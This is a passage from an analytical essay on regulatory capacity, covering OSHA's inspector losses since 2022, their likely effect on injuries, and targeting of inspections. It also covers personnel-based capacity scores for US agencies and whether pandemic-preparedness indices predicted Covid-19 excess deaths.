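These experiments change the number of visits, but none cuts an inspectorate's staff. Governments don't dismiss inspectors at random, but cuts that fall unevenly can serve as a natural experiment. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 but 110 fewer by June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Once injury records for the period are complete, researchers could compare dangerous workplaces near OSHA offices that lost many inspectors with similar ones near offices that lost few.

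The evidence so far can't show whether the 2025 drop in inspections caused harm. All the studies that Schubert and colleagues collected predate the pandemic. ISHN's *OSHA Inspections Drop, Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries at Longtime Low* uses injury statistics from 2024, before the drop, so its low figures don't show that the cuts were harmless. A newer construction analysis, *Building Safer Sites* (2025), reports a 17.3 percent lower chance of later incidents after inspections that began with a complaint. But it compares these sites with other inspected sites, so it cannot show what happens without an inspection.

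OSHA's budget plan for the 2026 fiscal year included nearly 10,000 fewer inspections, according to Inside Climate News' *OSHA Just Reduced the Value of a Worker's Life*. The experiments measured planned inspections, not visits prompted by accidents, complaints or referrals. Planned inspections made up 46 percent of OSHA's total in 2015, according to Li and Singleton. If both kinds are cut by the same proportion, OSHA would do about 4,600 fewer planned inspections. At 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection, a rough estimate is 11,000 more serious injuries over the following five years.

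| Case | Planned inspections lost | Serious injuries prevented by each | Extra serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious effect (Arnold Ventures) | 4,600 | 0.8 | about 3,700 |
| Published effect (Johnson and colleagues) | 4,600 | 2.4 | about 11,000 |
| Published effect, with the whole cut falling on planned inspections | 10,000 | 2.4 | about 24,000 |

The last row matters because an agency can hardly ignore a death or a complaint, so planned visits are the easiest to drop. The estimate assumes that visits after complaints prevent nothing, which surely understates their effect. It also treats every planned inspection as if it took place at one of the large, dangerous workplaces on OSHA's lists, and so overstates the effect of visiting places like small building sites, which have fewer injuries to prevent.

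Even 11,000 injuries would barely show in national statistics. Over five years they come to 2,200 a year, while American private employers record more than two million injuries and illnesses annually. If inspections stayed at the lower level, the effects of successive years would add up to about 11,000 injuries a year, still well under 1 percent of the total. The national injury rate could therefore keep falling during a severe cut in inspections, for instance because jobs move out of factories, so it doesn't support either side of the argument.

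In Reason's *Will Deregulation Kill Workers?*, the economist Leeth argues that firms have much stronger motives for safety than OSHA's fines. He has estimated that they pay workers an extra $100 billion a year to accept risky jobs, and they also face lawsuits. This is a good argument against expecting a surge of deaths when an agency loses 40 inspectors. It doesn't show that the inspectors were useless, because workplaces not selected for inspection in the lottery had more injuries than those selected, even though both groups faced the same wage and legal pressures.

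### Fewer inspectors, better aimed

The better objection to counting inspectors is that an agency could do as much with fewer of them if it sent them to the right places. Johnson and colleagues supply strong support for it. They simulated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. Their figures appear in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024):

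- If OSHA had chosen the workplaces with the most injuries over several past years, it would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as it did.
- If it had used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries, it would have prevented 2.1 times as many.
- If it had used machine learning to predict where a visit would prevent the most injuries, it would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

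Most of the gain therefore doesn't require machine learning. OSHA's rule used a single year's injury rate, which fluctuates, so it sent inspectors to many workplaces that had merely been unlucky that year. An average over several years identifies the workplaces that are consistently dangerous.

On these numbers, OSHA could use better targeting to nearly halve its planned inspections and still prevent as many injuries as the old program did. The cut in the estimate above would remove about 28 percent of them, so better targeting could more than make up for it. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the three researchers recommend the method partly because Congress is unlikely to give agencies more money.

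But a fully staffed agency can use the better list too. If OSHA adopts it and keeps its inspectors, it prevents almost twice as many injuries as before. Cutting inspectors would give up some of that gain, though less than if the agency cut visits at random, because it would drop the least useful ones first. Better targeting can therefore make the harm from a cut harder to see, but it doesn't remove it.

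A computer can rank factories, but an inspector still has to visit the ones at the top of the list, look for machines without guards and discuss the problems with managers. The ranking needs staff as well. OSHA audited the injury reports and fined firms that misreported. Without those checks, employers could move down the list by hiding accidents.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, Karanicolas (2024) accepts that the efficiency gains from automated tools are easy to understand. He notes that the Environmental Protection Agency is experimenting with choosing inspection targets automatically. He also wants agencies to audit their pilot projects, tell the public how the systems perform and retire the ones that fail. This adds to the cost of using the tools, and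 an agency that has lost its analysts will find it difficult. The report therefore supports using such tools, but it offers little encouragement to a finance ministry that hopes to buy one instead of employing staff.

The most serious weakness of targeting is that it can miss new hazards. The researchers' models use a workplace's past injuries, industry, size, previous inspections, complaints and record of paying bills. Models trained on 2001–2006 did about as well on the lists for 2007–2010 as models trained on the whole decade, which is good evidence that they work while the dangers stay much the same. But if a factory starts using a new solvent that damages the lungs after ten years, the harm won't appear in its injury record until then, and inspectors who follow the model will go elsewhere.

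Data on illness are weak even for old hazards. Johnson and colleagues note that employers report sudden, obvious injuries such as amputations quite accurately, but slow or hard-to-diagnose conditions much less so. Schubert and colleagues found no study of whether inspections reduce occupational disease. Targeting models and experiments that measure inspections by counting injuries would therefore largely miss the lung diseases that miners develop after years of breathing coal and silica dust. A statistical team at the University of Pennsylvania argued in The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) that OSHA, by following injury rates alone, visited many safe firms and missed grave dangers elsewhere.

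OSHA has since revived the program, and the version it announced in May 2025 still selects workplaces using past injury data, now from 2021 to 2023, according to Claims Journal (2025). It also covers some workplaces that report suspiciously few injuries or fail to report at all. This helps inspectors find concealed injuries, but not dangers that nobody has recognized.

One remedy is to keep some visits random. Random visits find fewer known offenders, as the Gujarat experiment showed, but they can turn up problems that the model would not have predicted. They also provide the comparison group that made these studies possible. A shrinking agency would want to cut random visits first, since on any given day a visit to a known offender prevents more harm. Injury counts therefore understate how much spare inspectors matter for new hazards, although no experiment has measured by how much.

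The lotteries also hold the quality of the inspectorate fixed. They compare firms that Cal/OSHA's inspectors visited with firms they skipped, so they measure the effect of a visit by those inspectors. If an agency loses its most experienced people, each remaining visit may achieve less, and the estimate of 11,000 injuries leaves that out. Because every workplace in the lotteries had the same regulator, they provide no evidence on carry-over, that is, whether one agency's strength or weakness goes along with another's.

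## Staffing records of labor inspectorates and other regulators

The lotteries measure what one inspection achieves, but to judge how far a regulator has weakened, we also need to know how many inspectors it has lost. We start with OSHA because the agency, its internal watchdog and the unions all publish inspector counts. The counts for 2024 to 2026 range from 618 to 1,720, mostly because they refer to different dates and include different people.

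### Counting OSHA's inspectors

In February 2026 an OSHA spokeswoman gave the number of federal inspectors at the end of each fiscal year (September 30), as reported in Business Insurance's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*. She was responding to the Labor Department's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, who had reported a steep fall in inspectors between two other dates. Barab (2026), a former deputy head of OSHA and a sharp critic of the Trump administration, discusses the Inspector General's report.

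| Date | Federal inspectors | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 750 | OSHA |
| September 2022 | 892 | OSHA |
| September 2023 | 878 | OSHA |
| February 2024 | 846 | Inspector General |
| September 2024 | 812 | OSHA |
| June 2025 | 736 | Inspector General |
| September 2025 | 629 | OSHA |

The two sets of figures are consistent. OSHA gained 142 inspectors in fiscal 2022, lost 80 over the next two years and then lost 183, more than a fifth of its inspectors, in fiscal 2025. More than half of the 2025 losses came after June. The government had offered federal employees pay until the end of September 2025 if they agreed to resign, which may explain the timing.

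The decline in inspector numbers began before the second Trump administration and sped up under it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) attributes the losses to attrition and to a hiring freeze that it dates to January 2023, under President Biden. The size of the decline depends on the starting year. Inspector numbers fell 29 percent from September 2022 to September 2025, but only 16 percent from September 2021, when the series begins at a low point.

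The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, publishes its own count of workplace safety inspectors every spring in *Death on the Job*. The 2026 edition lists 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 state inspectors, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The state inspectors work for states that run their own safety programs, which OSHA approves and partly funds.

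State programs have added inspectors while federal OSHA has lost them. According to AFGE, a union of government employees, the 2023 edition listed 900 federal and 971 state inspectors. Between the two editions, the federal number fell by 31 percent and the state number rose by 6 percent, so the combined total fell by 12 percent. Workers in California, which has its own program, have lost much less protection than workers in Texas, which relies on federal OSHA.

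The largest figure, 1,720, is a projection for 2026 that includes state staff, according to the spokeswoman. The Inspector General set it beside the federal counts, which makes it look as if OSHA were about to more than double its inspectors. If the states keep their 1,033, the projection leaves about 687 federal inspectors, 58 more than in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's statement that OSHA "currently" has one inspector for every 84,000 workers seems to rest on the same projection, since 144 million workers divided by 1,720 gives almost exactly that. The AFL-CIO's count of 1,651 gives one for every 87,000.

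David Keeling, the head of OSHA, told Bloomberg Law in February 2026 that he wanted to start filling 180 vacant inspector posts. Filling all of them would bring the agency back to roughly its size in September 2024.

### One visit every 191 years

The most quoted figure in *Death on the Job* is that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, up from 84 years in 1991. Despite this wording, the figure depends on the number of inspections, not inspectors. It was already 190 years in the 2023 edition, according to Salon's *"Unconscionable": Uncle Sam spends just $3.99 on job safety* (2023), when OSHA had nearly 900 inspectors, and 186 years in the next edition, according to ASSP's *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. If it depended on the number of inspectors, the loss of almost a third of them would have pushed it well past 250 years.

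The 191-year figure is the number of workplaces federal OSHA is responsible for divided by the number of inspections it makes in a year. OSHA made 30,283 inspections in fiscal 2025, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The figure therefore implies about 5.8 million workplaces, roughly half of the 12 million that federal and state programs cover together.

The 191-year figure is an average, and OSHA doesn't inspect workplaces in turn. About half of its inspections in 2025 were at construction sites. Congress also forbids routine inspections of firms with 10 or fewer employees in industries with below-average injury rates. Many workplaces in the calculation can therefore expect a visit only after a complaint or an accident, and a large, dangerous factory can expect one much sooner than the average suggests.

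The time it would take to inspect every workplace once is mainly useful for comparing years. It was 84 years in 1991 and has more than doubled since, mostly because there are more workplaces. *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (Common Dreams, 2026) cites AFL-CIO figures showing that the number of workplaces has grown by 85 percent since the early 1990s. That growth alone would have raised the figure to about 155 years, and a fall in inspections accounts for the rest of the increase.

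The AFL-CIO campaigns for more money for OSHA, which affects how it presents its figures more than the figures themselves. It chooses figures that make the agency look small, but its staffing counts differ from OSHA's own by less than 2 percent (900 against 892 in 2022, and 618 against 629 in 2025).

The 2026 edition of the AFL-CIO report gives 5.0 federal inspectors per million workers, the lowest in at least 45 years, and spending of $3.85 per worker, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. The spending figure implies about 164 million workers, so 5.0 per million means about 820 inspectors, not 618, probably because the federation's long series also counts supervisors. The trend is still informative as long as the federation counts the same way each year, but dividing one of its figures by another is unreliable.

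### Fewer visits, and different ones

Estimates of how much workplace safety inspections fell in 2025 differ. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office counted 29,229 inspections between April and September 2024 and 23,531 in the same months of 2025, a 19 percent drop, according to ISHN. These counts can't cover federal inspections alone, since OSHA reported only 30,283 for the whole fiscal year. FastDOL (2026), a newsletter that analyzes Labor Department data, found that federal inspections fell 13.5 percent between the same two periods while state inspections rose 5.3 percent.

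OSHA's records support the smaller figure. In fiscal 2024 it made 17,170 planned inspections and about as many in response to complaints, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025). That suggests a total of about 34,000, which would make the 2025 total about 12 percent lower.

Warren and five other Democratic senators also found 42 percent fewer willful violations, which are those an employer commits knowingly or with plain indifference to the law. Inspections fell by much less, so each inspection produced fewer of these citations on average. This could reflect a choice about enforcement if inspectors have orders to go easier on employers, which the senators are investigating. It could also reflect lost capacity, because willful cases take experience and time to prove and OSHA had lost many inspectors. Or it could be an artifact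 of the data, because the agency has six months to issue a citation and a count made too early would miss some from the later inspections. The count of citations alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The larger fall comes in fiscal year 2026, for which OSHA planned 20,855 inspections, 31 percent fewer than it made in 2025. If it kept to the plan, the AFL-CIO's figure of 191 years would rise to about 277. Inspectors who left in September 2025 had worked for most of that fiscal year, so their absence affects inspections only in the following one.

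The planned cuts are uneven. OSHA divides its inspections into safety inspections, for dangers such as falls and unguarded machines, and health inspections, for harmful exposures such as dust and chemicals.

| Fiscal year | Safety inspections | Health inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (made) | 25,257 | 5,026 | 30,283 |
| 2026 (planned) | 18,769 | 2,086 | 20,855 |
| 2027 (planned) | 19,836 | 2,204 | 22,040 |

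Under OSHA's plans, safety inspections would fall by about a quarter in 2026 and health inspections by 58 percent. The cut in health inspections matters for new hazards because these inspections are one of the few ways the agency can notice slow-acting substances that injury records miss. Actual numbers may differ from the plans, however, and agencies have reason to set targets they can meet. In 2025 OSHA missed its inspection target by 4 percent but beat its target for complex, high-impact inspections by 39 percent.

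Planned visits also make up a shrinking share of OSHA's inspections. The agency expects 70 to 80 percent of its 2027 inspections to follow a complaint, an accident or another event. FastDOL found that the planned share fell from 45 percent before October 2025 to 40 percent afterward, although employers' attorneys told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 to expect more unannounced, targeted inspections in 2026. Even at 40 percent, OSHA would make only about 8,300 planned inspections in 2026, fewer than half as many as in 2024. That is close to the worst case in the earlier estimate of extra injuries, in which the whole cut falls on planned visits.

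The agency also intends to delegate more to employers. It expects to handle three quarters of severe injury reports through "rapid response investigations", in which the employer looks into the accident and reports back. It proposes to let employers answer some complaints before an inspector visits, and to limit its use of their self-audits as evidence against them. This may free inspectors for more serious cases, but it works only if employers report honestly.

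Missing injury reports limit the better targeting that might make up for OSHA's lost inspectors, since the computer can rank only the workplaces that report. In November 2026 the Inspector General repeated an earlier finding that an average of 59 percent of establishments failed to file their required injury reports between 2016 and 2020, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA couldn't tell which establishments had to file, so it couldn't remind them or effectively cite them. These failures date from well before the recent cuts.

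The Inspector General also found that, over 14 months, OSHA may have made nearly 500 inspections of small, low-risk employers that Congress has put off limits. OSHA reviewed 27 of these files and concluded that four inspections met none of the legal exceptions and that the rest had been miscoded.

### Losing staff without losing money

OSHA lost staff even though its budget hardly shrank. The White House asked Congress to cut the budget from $632 million to $582 million for fiscal 2026, but Congress approved $629 million. Funding for federal enforcement stayed at $243 million from 2023 to 2026, while the full-time posts it paid for fell by 20 percent, from 1,467 to 1,176. Pay rises and other costs account for part of the drop, but most of the posts disappeared because the agency didn't replace people who left.

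Capacity would have looked almost unchanged to anyone who judged it by appropriations. This is a problem for studies of regulators because budgets are much easier to find than staffing records.

Once posts are empty, the government can cut their funding. In its fiscal 2027 request, the administration again asks for $582 million and lists a saving of $29.5 million and 77 posts under "staff attrition". This turns a temporary vacancy into a permanent cut without anyone having to argue that the work is unnecessary. The request would also leave enforcement with 104 fewer posts than in 2026, although Keeling wants to hire 180 inspectors. Congress may again refuse the proposed budget.

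The posts under each heading show what the administration wants the agency to become:

| Activity | Posts, 2025 | Posts, 2026 | Posts requested, 2027 | Change, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal enforcement | 1,271 | 1,176 | 1,072 | −16% |
| Writing safety and health standards | 72 | 48 | 44 | −39% |
| Whistleblower protection | 141 | 114 | 76 | −46% |
| Technical support | 89 | 74 | 68 | −24% |
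| Advice to employers | 171 | 183 | 243 | +42% |
| Statistics | 15 | 16 | 21 | +40% |
| Executive direction | 38 | 28 | 26 | −32% |
| Total | 1,797 | 1,639 | 1,550 | −14% |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Most of the whistleblower cut reflects work moving to another office in the department, and 39 of the new advisory posts come from enforcement, where experienced inspectors would spend more of their time advising employers.

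OSHA has lost people who write standards, and this is the staffing loss that bears most directly on new hazards. The agency needs them to show that a danger exists, that a new rule would reduce it and that firms can afford to comply. In fiscal 2025 they spent much of their time removing or loosening rules. The agency had planned three proposals of any kind that year but published 24 deregulatory ones. For 2026 it planned 25 final rules, after two in 2025. OSHA maintains that its remaining staff can meet the president's goals. That may be true, but those goals are mostly deregulatory, and an agency staffed to meet them would have few people free to write a rule on an unfamiliar chemical.

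The increase for statistics would pay for AI and data analysis, which OSHA hopes will help it spot emerging hazards earlier. The increase is fairly small, at $6.5 million and five posts, and the analysis depends on injury reports that many employers do not file.

### The long decline and the recent one

Over a longer period, OSHA shrank mainly relative to its workload. By the AFL-CIO's count, the agency had about 15 inspectors per million workers at its peak in 1980, three times as many as now. Since the early 1990s its total staff has fallen by 26 percent and its inspectors by 16 percent, according to Lab Manager's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*, while the number of workers grew by 44 percent. The number of inspectors per worker therefore fell by 42 percent, and it would have fallen by 31 percent even if OSHA had kept every inspector. Most of the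 decline since the early 1990s is thus policy drift in Hacker's sense.

OSHA's total staff fell from 1,995 in 2017 to 1,865 in 2020, rose to 2,069 in 2023 and fell to 1,962 in 2024. The drop to 1,639 in 2026 was much steeper than any other in the decade.

Other American regulators did not shrink along with OSHA before 2025. In the Regulators' Budget, an annual series from George Washington University and the Weidenbaum Center in St. Louis, the total staff of federal regulatory agencies grew from about 57,000 in 1960 to roughly 280,000 around 2020. Much of the later growth came from airport security screeners, whom the government began to employ after the attacks of September 2001, so the series greatly overstates the growth in people who write rules or inspect firms. Still, the government built a very large new safety workforce while its labor inspectorate was shrinking. This is evidence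 against carry-over from weakened regulators to new risks, at least when the new risk frightens voters.

The losses since 2025 are more widespread. Federal civilian employment fell by roughly a tenth between late 2024 and early 2026. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department shrank by 19 percent between the end of 2024 and July 2026, according to a study by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the civil service, reported in Newhouse (2026), *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. These offices do not regulate workplace safety, but they lost staff at about the same rate as OSHA, probably for some of the same reasons, such as hiring freezes and offers to resign.

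In the formula C = G + S, this looks like a fall in G, the capacity that agencies share. The number of OSHA inspectors fell at more than twice the government-wide rate, which suggests either that S fell too or that a general offer to resign shrinks some workforces more than others. But the agencies declined together because one government cut them all at once, not because one agency's weakness spread to the others.

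Shrinking the inspectors general's offices also makes it harder to learn how regulators are doing. President Trump dismissed the Labor Department's inspector general in January 2025 and later appointed Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. Barab was surprised that a critical report on OSHA still came out under D'Esposito. Such a report is fairly good evidence because it embarrasses the administration that appointed the inspector general, and fewer auditors will produce fewer findings of this kind.

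The mine safety agency, too, had problems before the latest cuts. According to Barab, the Inspector General found in 2023 that the Mine Safety and Health Administration had failed to make an estimated 1,589 mandatory inspections between fiscal 2018 and 2021, even though it had reported completing nearly all of them. An audit in 2011 had found similar problems. The Inspector General's review of 2018 to 2023 also found inconsistent guidance, too little training and gaps in equipment in the agency's plans for a large mine disaster (Bloomberg Law, *Safety Agency Not Prepared for Major Mine Disaster, Report Finds*, 2026). A former head of the agency says it has since lost hundreds of staff.

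### Britain and international comparisons

Britain weakened its workplace safety inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive, before OSHA's recent losses. In 2010 the government decided to cut the agency's public funding by 35 percent over four years, and in 2011 ministers told it to make about a third fewer planned inspections. Unlike OSHA's losses, these cuts appeared in the government's published spending plans. The agency lost about a third of its staff over the decade.

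Two later changes make the record harder to interpret. From 2012 the agency charged firms it found breaking the law for its inspectors' time, so its income fell less than its public funding. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, Parliament also made it the regulator of high-rise buildings, and it hired staff for that work, so a later rise in its headcount doesn't mean that the number of factory inspectors recovered.

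The ILO's rough benchmark for industrialized economies is one inspector per 10,000 workers. The United States has 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 144 million workers, or about 0.11 per 10,000. This exaggerates the gap, because OSHA's inspectors check only safety and health, while a separate agency, the Wage and Hour Division, enforces minimum pay. Japan's labor standards inspectors handle both, so comparing them with OSHA's inspectors alone would make the United States look worse than it is.

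In federal countries such as Canada and Australia, provinces and states employ most of the inspectors, so a count for the national government alone would cover only a small part of the workforce, just as OSHA's count of 629 excludes more than a thousand state inspectors. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive shares the work with local councils, which inspect most shops and offices. The ILO warns against ranking countries by these figures because governments define "inspector" differently. Changes within one country over time are more reliable evidence than differences between countries, provided that the government keeps counting the same people.

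## Statistical studies of whether measured capacity predicts later performance

A count of inspectors shows how far an agency has shrunk, but not what it can still do or whether the loss will matter when it takes on a new task. To find out, researchers need a measure of capacity that applies to many agencies and predates the performance they want to predict. They have built such measures for American rule-writing agencies and for countries facing Covid-19.

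### Scoring agencies from personnel records

Researchers have usually measured an American agency's capacity by counting its employees or by asking senior officials to rate the skill of each agency's staff. Headcounts don't measure expertise, and officials' ratings also reflect politics, recent news and rivalries between agencies. In his 2023 paper, Bednar instead used the files of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel department, which list each employee's job, pay, education and length of service. The files for 1998 to 2021 contain over 190 million records, because each employee appears again at every update.

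He measured capacity for one task, making policy, because all agencies do some of it and follow similar procedures. He read the government's standard descriptions of each occupation and kept the jobs with duties such as "developing regulations". Lawyers and budget analysts stayed in, and tax auditors and border patrol officers dropped out. For each agency in each year, he then calculated five indicators:

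- the share of policy staff with a college degree (74 percent on average)
- their average length of service (15.6 years)
- their average salary (about $116,000 in 2020 dollars), which affects whether an agency can keep people whom private firms would also hire
- the share of the agency's employees who work in policy jobs (about half), a rough sign of whether the agency is organized around that work
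- the number of policy staff, on a logarithmic scale

Bednar treats capacity as a hidden quantity that affects all five indicators:

indicator = average + weight × capacity + error.

A Bayesian model estimates the weights and each agency's capacity together, starting from loose assumptions and revising them with the data. Examiners use similar models to estimate a student's ability from test answers, giving more weight to the questions that best separate strong students from weak ones. The model produced 5,590 yearly scores for 261 agencies. The scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and range from −2.38 to 3.59.

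He first checked whether the ranking looked sensible. Eight of the ten highest-scoring agencies are mainly regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Department of Homeland Security comes last. Ranking agencies by the number of policy staff gives almost the opposite order, with the Department of Veterans Affairs at the top despite its staffing scandal. The check is partly circular because the share of staff in policy jobs is one of the five indicators, so a department with many border guards will score badly.

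The scores can also be a poor guide to deregulatory drift. Suppose an agency has 100 policy staff with an average of 15.6 years of service, and a hiring freeze stops it from replacing 20 newcomers who leave after two years. The average length of service rises to 19 years, a full standard deviation, while the number of staff falls by only a tenth of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. The agency's score could rise even though it has lost a fifth of its people and most of its next generation. The scores also leave out inspectors' work, so they would have missed much of what happened at OSHA.

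### Independence from the president

Bednar used the scores to test whether agencies have more capacity when Congress protects them from the president, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts that protected agencies will have more expertise. As predicted, Bednar found that one standard deviation more independence was associated with more than a quarter of a standard deviation more capacity.

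Neal Devins and David Lewis had found no such difference when they surveyed officials about how skilled each agency was. Bednar suggests that the two measures capture different things. His scores record education and experience in policy jobs, while the survey may better reflect teamwork and management, which personnel files hardly show. Independence may therefore help an agency attract and keep experts without making it better managed.

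### Finishing rules

A stronger check on the scores is whether they predict what agencies later do. To make a rule, an American agency must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, answer the important ones and then issue a final version. Bednar's 2023 paper examines significant rules that agencies began in the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump. At any given moment, an agency that scored one standard deviation above average was 12 percent more likely than an average agency to finish a pending rule, and one that scored one standard deviation below was 10 percent less likely.

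In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) extended the test to 5,161 rules from 152 agencies. He left out routine rules and rules begun under an earlier president. Presidents tend to build up the agencies they care about, so he measured each agency's capacity before the president took office to keep that president's interest in a rule from raising the score. He also controlled for the agency's workload, its use of contractors, its independence and how far its politics usually differed from the president's.

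Agencies finished 64 percent of these rules by the end of the president's first term. Bednar reports that at any moment a high-capacity agency (one standard deviation above average) was 57 percent more likely to finish a rule, and a low-capacity agency about 26 percent less likely. These figures are inconsistent, because equal steps above and below average should have reciprocal effects in this kind of model, so 57 percent more likely should go with 36 percent less likely. As reported, they imply that if an average agency finishes 64 percent of its rules in a term, a high-capacity one finishes about 80 percent and a low-capacity one about 53 percent. The true gap may well be smaller. The direction of the effect is more certain, since higher-capacity agencies finished rules faster in all three samples he tried.

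He also tested whether a president's firm control of an agency can make up for its weakness. In the full sample, it did not. Strong agencies finished rules sooner when the president had more control over them, but weak agencies took about as long either way. This finding is less certain than the main one, because the pattern disappears when he leaves out the independent commissions. Weak agencies also proposed fewer significant rules. An agency one standard deviation above average in capacity proposed about nine more per term than an average agency, and the overall average was about 16.

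An agency can finish a rule and still get it wrong. Bednar mentions a rule on emissions from kilns that the Environmental Protection Agency had to amend in 1993 because a mistaken formula implied that people could safely eat 4.4 pounds of hazardous residue a day. The first Trump administration finished 68 percent of its rules, a larger share than Bush's or Obama's, but often lost when opponents challenged them in court.

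The rulemaking results are good evidence that capacity matters within an agency's own field. They are only indirect evidence about new hazards, since most of the rules did not address one. But an agency that is slow to write ordinary rules will probably also be slow to write a rule on an unfamiliar danger, and that rule will need more research.

### What the spread between agencies implies

All 261 agencies answer to the same Congress and hire under broadly similar personnel laws. If C = G + S, they all have roughly the same general capacity G in a given year, so almost all the variation in their scores must come from specific capacity S. Scores vary widely even within one department. At the Department of Justice, the office that runs the immigration courts scores fairly high, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Drug Enforcement Administration score low. Part of the difference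 reflects the agencies' purposes, since the FBI needs investigators more than rule writers.

A state's general condition may be a poor guide to how a new agency turns out, as two agencies founded during the period illustrate. The Department of Homeland Security, opened in 2003, has the lowest average score of the major agencies, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, opened in 2011, ranks among the top ten. Congress assembled Homeland Security largely from existing agencies, but gave the bureau a new staff and unusually strong protection from the president. Design and political will at the founding seem to have mattered more than the health of existing agencies.

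Bureaus inside Homeland Security do seem to share weaknesses, and they have some of the lowest scores in the government. The department had no central policy office until 2005, and it sent even decisions about border guards' uniforms to the White House. Bednar suggests that support offices like this one may help or hold back all the bureaus in a department. If so, a new regulator may be weaker in a poorly run department, even if agencies elsewhere in the state have no effect on it.

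This doesn't rule out carry-over between countries, because data from one country can't show how much G varies across them. G also seems to have changed little within the United States, because most agencies' scores barely moved in 24 years.

### Covid-19 as a test with a new risk

Covid-19 comes closest to a test of whether capacity measured in advance predicts how well states handle a new danger. In October 2019, two months before the outbreak, researchers published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to deal with epidemics. It covers preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and the wider "risk environment", which includes the quality of government. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both had some of the highest reported death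 rates among rich countries during the first year of the pandemic.

Early statistical studies suggested that the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well countries would handle COVID-19, or even that countries with higher scores did worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020. Higher index scores were weakly correlated with more deaths (0.31). The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment of countries' readiness run by the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests.

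Many of these studies relied on reported Covid-19 deaths, which depend on how many of those deaths a country identifies. A country with few laboratories reports few Covid-19 deaths and also gets a low capacity score. Countries with high scores also tend to be richer and to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Both problems make the performance of well-prepared countries look worse than it was.

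Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. To correct for under-reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths (deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times) for 2020 and 2021. To correct for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if each age group had the same Covid-19 death rate as in the United States.

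Suppose, with invented figures, that the American death rate is 1 per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 people above that age. At those rates, a country of a million people with 10% over 65 would have 900 + 1,500 = 2,400 expected deaths. If 1,200 people died, its ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 0.5. A country of the same size with 30% over 65 would have 700 + 4,500 = 5,200 expected deaths. If 2,600 people died, its ratio would also be 0.5, although it had more than twice as many deaths.

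Before the age correction, countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths, though the correlation was 0.11 and could easily be chance. After the correction, they tended to have fewer, with a correlation of −0.39. The index therefore accounts for about 15 percent of the differences between countries in corrected excess deaths. The link remained when the researchers controlled for national income.

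The reversal seems to be real, because other researchers found much the same. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, the link between the index and death rates 300 days after a country's first case changed with each correction:

| Death rate used | Change in death rate for a 10 percent higher index score |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher |
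| Corrected for missing reports | 7% lower |
| Corrected for missing reports and age | 10% lower |

The relationship between measured capacity and pandemic death rates changed over time in Goldschmidt (2022), *The Global Health Security Index*, which covered the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (a correlation of −0.55).

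There are still reasons for caution about Ledesma and colleagues' result. It did not hold when they used excess death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which they say depend more on reported deaths. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. Their main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, so a country could have earned a higher score by building laboratories after the virus arrived.

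In their 2025 study *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson avoided the last problem by using the 2019 scores. They also separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories, because islands can close their borders more easily. Islands averaged far fewer excess deaths (59 per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere), whatever their scores. Among the others, better scores predicted fewer excess deaths even after controls for national income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer. This is the best evidence that capacity measured before a new hazard arrives helps against it.

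### General or specific capacity?

The index also allows a rough comparison between a state's general capacity and its specific capacity for epidemics. These are some of the correlations with age-adjusted excess deaths that Ledesma and colleagues found, where a figure further below zero means a stronger link with fewer deaths:

| Measure in the 2021 index | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
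| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Whole risk environment category | −0.59 |
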